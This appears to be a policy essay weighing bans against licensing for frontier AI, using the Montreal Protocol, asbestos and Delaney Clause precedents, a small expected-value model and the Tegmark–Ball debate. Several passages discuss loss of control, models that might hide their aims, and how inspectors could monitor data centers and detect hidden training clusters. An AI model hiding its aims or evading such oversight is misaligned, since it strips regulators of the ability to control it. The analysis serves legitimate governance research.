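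The Delaney Clause's ban may have increased the risk from pesticides. A National Academy of Sciences panel pointed out in 1987 that the ban could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and applied a licensing standard instead, requiring "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" and an extra margin of safety for children.

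The clause still applies to other additives, and Congress has accepted its zero-tolerance rule where compliance was easy. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye, because it caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans. Manufacturers had other red dyes, so this ban caused much less trouble than the proposed ban on saccharin.

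### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 listed five CFCs and three related chemicals, called halons, and limited how much of them each country could make and use.

The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence of damage grew and substitutes appeared, governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the end of 1995. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. If negotiators can't reach consensus on a faster schedule for chemicals already covered, a two-thirds majority can impose it on every member. Under MIRI's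 draft, either the United States or China could block a tighter limit after 30 days. This matters more for AI because the limit would need tightening every year.

The Montreal Protocol also allows exceptions for essential uses. A use is essential if it has no feasible alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Asthma inhalers qualified for years, until manufacturers had developed new propellants.

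Some substitutes for CFCs were also harmful. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't deplete the ozone layer, but the one that replaced CFCs in car air conditioners traps more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs too.

The best evidence about cheating concerns CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US government's ocean and weather agency and his colleagues reported that the gas's concentration in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries were reporting almost no production. The next year another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Environmental investigators had also found Chinese foam makers who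 admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. China cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

Detection took about five years, and was possible because the gas leaks into air that anyone can sample. The delay was tolerable because a few years of illegal foam production only slightly slowed the ozone layer's recovery, which scientists expect to be complete over most of the world by about 2040.

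### Asbestos

Asbestos is an easily identified mineral that causes cancer, yet the United States took decades to ban it. After ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule in 1989 that would have ended almost all uses by 1997. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

The statute required EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. The court found that the agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, but had not properly considered measures in between, such as labels or limits on exposure. The agency had also given too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well. EPA estimated that the whole rule would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future ones, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The court was particularly critical of the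 figures for pipes, shingles and coatings, which it put at about seven lives saved for $200 million to $300 million.

EPA therefore had to do much of the work a ban is supposed to avoid. The statute required it to show that no lesser safeguard was adequate, which meant specifying and costing each one. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still in use. By then American asbestos consumption had fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred, largely because manufacturers feared lawsuits. Even so, EPA gave some chlorine makers up to 12 years to convert equipment that used asbestos.

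If Congress wants an agency to be able to ban frontier AI, it would do better to define the forbidden act in the statute than to allow a ban only when milder measures wouldn't work. Under that condition, a court could ask the agency to prove that no set of safeguards would be enough, which nobody can prove.

### How AI compares

Bans have worked best when officials could identify the banned product, users had a substitute, few companies made the product, and violations were easy to detect. CFCs met all four conditions fairly well.

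Anyone with access to the computers can identify a training run above 10^24 operations, but they can't identify superintelligence in the same way. The same 10^24 operations will also produce a more capable model next year than this year, whereas a molecule of CFC-11 does the same damage in any year. An AI ban would therefore need a body that keeps revising the definition of what is banned.

Today's models and specialised systems for medicine or driving could partly substitute for banned frontier AI. But nobody has a substitute for what developers hope to get from much stronger general models, and the saccharin episode shows how quickly legislators can give way when a popular product has no replacement. Exceptions would be hard to limit, since an army or a cancer institute could truthfully say that it has no feasible alternative. A ban on large training runs would also shift investment toward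 getting more from small ones, which would be harder to monitor.

AI chip production seems to depend on even fewer companies than CFC production did, which favors a ban. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. According to Scher and colleagues' draft, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

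Detection is the biggest weakness. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centers with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the same speed per chip as before, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 12 days. A legal data center with 100,000 chips could do it in under three hours. The smaller cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^26, so a ban with that limit would be much easier to enforce but would allow far more dangerous models.

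Inspectors would therefore have to watch the declared data centers continuously. The draft provides for cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. It would also let inspectors require slow connections between chips, so that the chips could run a finished model but not train a large one. Governments have never tried this on such a scale, and Scher and colleagues describe verification research as still at an early stage.

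A single undetected violation could also be fatal if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. So their draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a data center where someone is building it. The Montreal Protocol could rely on trade restrictions and diplomatic pressure because no single foam factory could do irreversible harm.

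## Which regime does better when the right safeguard is unknown

A licensing regulator may approve a model whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate. A ban may block a model that would have been safe, while somebody builds a dangerous one in secret. If nobody knows which safeguard is adequate, the choice between the regimes depends on how likely each of these mistakes is and how much harm it would do.

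### A small model

Suppose a government must either license a new class of AI models or ban it. The numbers here are invented to show what the answer depends on.

- *q* is the chance that the safeguard specified in the licence is adequate.
- *B* is the benefit of permission.
- *L* is the loss if the safeguard is inadequate.
- *r* is the share of that loss the regulator avoids by correcting the rule in time.
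- *e* is the chance that someone evades a ban and the loss *L* follows.
- *K* is the cost of enforcing a ban.

On average, permission is worth *B* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*L*, and a ban is worth −*K* − *eL*. Permission therefore does better when

(1 − q)(1 − r)L < B + K + eL

Let *B* be 1, *K* be 0.2 and *L* be 100, so that a catastrophe does a hundred times as much harm as the models do good.

| Share of loss avoided (*r*) | Chance of evasion (*e*) | Permission does better if *q* exceeds | Tolerable chance of an inadequate safeguard |
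|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.988 | 1.2% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.938 | 6.2% |

The regulator can reasonably accept a 12 percent chance that the safeguard is inadequate if it can prevent 90 percent of the loss after discovering its mistake, but only a tenth of that if it can prevent none. A 5 percent chance of evasion raises the tolerable risk, because the public then faces some danger even under a ban. A ban that might be evaded can still be the better choice. For example, with *q* at 0.9 and no chance of correction, permission has an expected loss of 10, compared with 5 under the ban.

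When *L* is enormous, as it would be for human extinction, *B* and *K* hardly matter. Permission then does better only if (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) is smaller than *e*. People who disagree about how useful AI will be could therefore still agree on which regime is better.

The model assumes that nobody evades a licensing law. If people would evade licensing as readily as a ban, the loss from evasion applies to both and cancels out, and the threshold for *q* goes back to 0.988. The model also adds up benefits and losses regardless of who gets them, and it leaves out political power and the passage of time. Nobody knows *q*, just as nobody knows the chance of catastrophe in the July FRONTIER bill's formula.

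### How fast a regulator can correct a mistake

*r* depends on how much of the harm happens before the rule is corrected. If harm builds up evenly over ten years and the regulator needs one year to fix the rule, *r* is 0.9. If the fix takes four years, *r* is 0.6 and *q* must exceed 0.97. If all the harm happens in the first week, *r* is close to zero however efficient the regulator is.

Four years is a realistic figure. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Carmakers did not meet the Clean Air Act's 1975 limit on carbon monoxide until 1981. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect.

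AI developers release models much faster than regulators write rules. Between early April and mid-June 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Anthropic released Fable. A developer that released a model every four months would release twelve during a four-year rulemaking.

Emergency halts raise *r* because a government can stop a model much faster than it can rewrite a rule, but how much they raise it depends on the harm. An article in Lawfare suggests that a few weeks' warning might have been enough for defenders against cyberattacks, but that vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare. It adds that the government may have no remedy once a developer has released a model's weights. A regulator could therefore reasonably be stricter about biological risks than about hacking, and stricter about open weights than about models that stay on the developer's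 servers.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes that laboratories accept outside supervision by contract, notes that older oversight systems dealt with slower risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. Successful correction in other industries is therefore weak evidence that *r* will be high for frontier AI.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the classic economic argument for delaying an irreversible decision. In their example, a government can preserve land now and still develop it later, but it can't get the wilderness back after developing it.

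Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Applied to a licence, let *P* be the payoff from permitting a model next year and *N* the payoff from refusing it. The value of learning before the decision is

E[max(P, N)] − max(E[P], E[N])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. A regulator that learns first can choose the better option in each case. One that doesn't learn has to choose whichever is better on average. The difference is never negative.

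Suppose the safeguard has a 99.5 percent chance of being adequate, *B* is 1, *L* is 100, *r* is 0 and enforcement costs nothing. Permission today is worth 1 − 0.005 × 100, or 0.5. Now suppose waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 0.8 but show for certain whether the safeguard works. The regulator would then permit the model only if the safeguard worked, so waiting is worth 0.995 × 0.8, or about 0.8. If the regulator learns nothing in that year, it faces the same expected loss for a smaller benefit, and waiting is worth only 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3.

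Fisher says explicitly that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. For a ban to have this value, an adequate safeguard must be more likely by the time the government lifts the ban, either because researchers have improved safeguards or because tests have weeded out bad ones.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how fast safety research would have to work. In its scenario, a laboratory at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at nearly everything, and has a 75 percent chance of losing control. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 5 percent and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up.

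Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed rate, this would take about 17 of the 30 months available if the laboratory used all its computation for safety. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the laboratory cannot keep both promises under any policy. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, the laboratory could keep both by working only on safety for the first year, then resuming development while still using its spare computation for safety. At 69 percent, an 8 percent chance of catastrophe would remain, and customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

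Slowing development can also increase the risk. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, limiting computation so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. His figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. But his result shows why a ban needs a research programme as well as a condition for lifting it.

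### The dispute between Tegmark and Ball

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan, opposed the statement. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* contains the transcript of their podcast debate about it.

Tegmark argued that learning from mistakes works well until a technology becomes so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable. Society could wait for car crashes before requiring seat belts, but it doesn't let people experiment with hydrogen bombs. He considered superintelligence too powerful for trial and error, and thought that waiting 20 years to build it safely would be far better than racing to build it in three.

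Tegmark's proposed law would list outcomes that society won't accept, such as a model helping terrorists make biological weapons, and sort AI systems into classes by risk. It would not define superintelligence. Companies would have to give independent experts a quantitative case that their systems were safe enough. Tegmark expected translation software to pass easily and superintelligence to fail, because nobody could yet show that it was safe enough. As Ball noticed, he was therefore defending a licensing law strict enough to ban superintelligence in practice.

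Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a standard, rather than for proof that the plane will never crash. Engineers know which statements together show that an aircraft is safe, but nobody has an equivalent list for a general-purpose model. This is Ball's best argument against an ordinary licence, though it does little to show that releasing the model would be safe.

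He also worried about how a licensing office would use its power. He said he would not be particularly concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But he expected politicians to add other questions, such as whether a model would destroy jobs, and threatened industries to use those questions to block useful technology. Tegmark agreed that such decisions could get very political and offered to start with one "very light requirement", a good quantitative case that a model would not overthrow the US government. The paperwork would be light, but the case would require estimating a probability that nobody knows how to calculate.

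For most AI, Ball preferred that courts make companies pay for harm and that standards develop gradually from experience. He conceded that liability works badly for extreme risks, because the damage could far exceed the company's assets. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, which gives it only 1 percent of the incentive it should have to be careful.

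For biology, Ball proposed regulating choke points in the physical world, for example by requiring laboratories that synthesise DNA to screen their orders. Screening is a good safeguard because it works whichever model a criminal uses, but it doesn't help against a model that has escaped its developer's control.

The host, Liron Shapira, thought the real disagreement was about the chance of disaster. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if AI stayed unregulated. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, though he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot. In the small model, with no correction and no evasion, permission does better with Ball's figure unless the loss is more than 12,000 times the benefit. With Tegmark's 90 percent, a ban does better even if there is an 88 percent chance that someone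 evades it.

Shapira predicted that the two would want similar policies if both put the chance at 25 percent. That seems only partly right, because Ball also fears tyranny. If he counted that danger against the ban and set *K* at 30, permission would still do better at 25 percent.

Ball opposed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, then supported the narrower Senate Bill 53 after OpenAI's o1 model showed how much deliberate reasoning improved performance in biology and hacking. Revising his position in response to evidence was sensible, but this approach works only if the evidence arrives before a catastrophe.

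### What a wrong refusal costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that refusal is expensive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that with superintelligence they would have 1,400. If *x* is the chance that building it kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

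(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

In the small model's terms, Bostrom makes the loss only slightly larger than the benefit, instead of a hundred times larger. His answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would give people 60 years instead of 40, the acceptable risk falls to 33 percent. He also counts only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller risk for the same cures.

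Bostrom accepts that some delay can be worthwhile, and finds that the best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting is usually pointless. But when the initial danger is extremely high and safety doesn't improve, in his model it is best never to launch.

Refusals also have more ordinary drawbacks. A model that finds security holes helps defenders as well as attackers, so blocking it leaves defenders with weaker tools. Some evidence about safety comes only from building and using models. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because later models did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. That is a fair point about 2023, but it is weak evidence about models whose first failure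 could do irreversible harm.

### Capture and concentrated power

Under licensing, established companies can press for requirements that they already meet and that newcomers can't afford. Officials can also use refusals to punish a company they dislike. Events in 2026 gave both sides of the debate reason to worry about official discretion, even without a licensing law.

According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House first stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, without specific legal authority or stated thresholds. In June Anthropic released Fable, a version with stronger safeguards. Within days, according to Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *Leviathan Waking*, officials learned of a way around some of those safeguards and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. When it did not, the government used export controls to bar everyone who was not a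 "U.S. person" from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its users' status, so it had to cut everyone off.

Ball wrote that developers now needed the government's approval in practice, whatever the June executive order said. He still rejected an "FDA for AI", but he wanted Congress to pass a law that would restrain the government as well as the industry. The FDA has to explain in writing why it refused a drug, and the company can appeal. In Ball's scheme, elected politicians would decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, and competing IVOs would work out how to measure it. This is a good division of labour, but it depends on the same missing measurements as the July FRONTIER bill.

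A ban leaves officials with fewer decisions about individual companies, so they have fewer chances to play favourites. But it can still concentrate power. Ball argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, so a government would have to exempt some group from the ban. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would also protect companies that already sell strong models from competition by better ones.

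Leaving AI unregulated could also concentrate power. Tegmark reported that some people signed the October statement because they feared superintelligence would put a few people in San Francisco in charge of everyone else's income. Under any regime, outsiders need to be able to see who has access to the strongest models and challenge the decisions that granted it.

### Hybrid regimes

A government can combine parts of a ban with parts of a licensing system. How well the combination works depends on whether the government is wrong about the hazard, the measurement or the required level of safety.

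| Hybrid | The rule misses a hazard | The test measures the wrong thing | Nobody knows the right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by default | Fails, because nobody asks about it | Survives only if the regulator distrusts the test | Survives if the regulator refuses when in doubt |
| Staged permission | Survives if early harm is small and visible | Survives if behaviour on a small scale predicts behaviour on a large one | Survives under the same conditions |
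| Expiring licence | Survives if someone finds the hazard before serious harm | Survives if someone finds the fault before serious harm | Survives if harm builds up slowly |
| Ban above a line, licensing below | Survives above the line only | Survives above the line, if the line itself is sound | Survives above the line, if the line is low enough |

Refusal by default protects the public when the regulator recognizes how little it knows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to set acceptable levels of risk among the field's unsolved problems, and a regulator can respond to that by refusing approval. But if it wrongly trusts a test, it will approve a dangerous model, believing it is safe. The law also has to specify what happens when the regulator runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a framework in which developers could release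 a model if the government had not finished evaluating it by a deadline. If the government had too few evaluators, models would then be approved by default.

Staged permission lets the regulator learn from small failures. Suppose *q* is 0.95, and *B* and *L* are 1 and 100 as before. Full permission has an expected value of 1 − 5, or −4. If the regulator first admits only 1 percent of customers, the trial has an expected loss of 0.04. Provided the trial would reveal any fault and the regulator would then stop the release, the remaining 99 percent add an expected 0.94, which brings the whole plan to 0.9. But this assumes that 1 percent of customers can do only 1 percent of the harm. If one user could cause the full catastrophe, the staged plan has an expected value of about −4.05, slightly worse than releasing the model to everyone at once.

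Koh and Sanguanmoo give staged permission a firmer theoretical basis. They study a regulator that knows less than the company, and a company that cares less than the public about harm or stands to gain more from success. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes the cap as evidence arrives, but lets the company go as slowly as it likes below the cap. If a company that is more eager than the public holds back anyway, it has probably learned something worrying, so the regulator has no reason to interfere. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee. They don't establish where the cap should be, and a frontier AI regulator doesn't know this either.

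Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that adoption should be gradual when some harm may be irreversible. They suggest that a regulator who can't tailor rules to each industry may do better to prohibit a technology where it could do the most harm until the risk falls. In their model, every year without a disaster makes a later one less likely, because disasters would tend to happen early. That is reasonable for AI in schools, but a year without a disaster from today's models is much weaker evidence about a stronger model that might hide its aims.

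An expiring licence puts the burden of proof back on the developer at each renewal. The regulator can then raise the required level of safeguards without first proving that the old level was dangerous. A short term also helps legally. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the government usually has to offer a hearing before it takes a licence away, unless its interest in acting first is very strong. A company has a weaker claim to a renewal that nobody promised it. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity stays valid while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. Unless Congress wrote an exception into an AI law, a slow agency could leave an outdated licence in force for years.

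Expiry can't undo harm or recall copied weights. It works much better against harms that build up over months, such as fraud, than against a sudden loss of control.

Banning models above a threshold and licensing those below it, as in MIRI's draft treaty, lets a government treat models differently according to how much of the damage it could undo. For weaker models, *r* is fairly high and developers can test many of the safeguards, so licensing makes sense. For the strongest models, *r* may be close to zero and nobody can show that *q* is above 0.988. The largest training runs are also the hardest to hide, which keeps *e* low. These conditions favour banning the strongest models, as long as officials can keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

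Staged and expiring licences suit models below the line, where mistakes are tolerable and the regulator can learn from them. Above it, the government would still have to pay for safety research and decide who may do it. If that research needs models stronger than the line allows, each exemption is a licence, and the official who grants it has to judge whether the containment is good enough.
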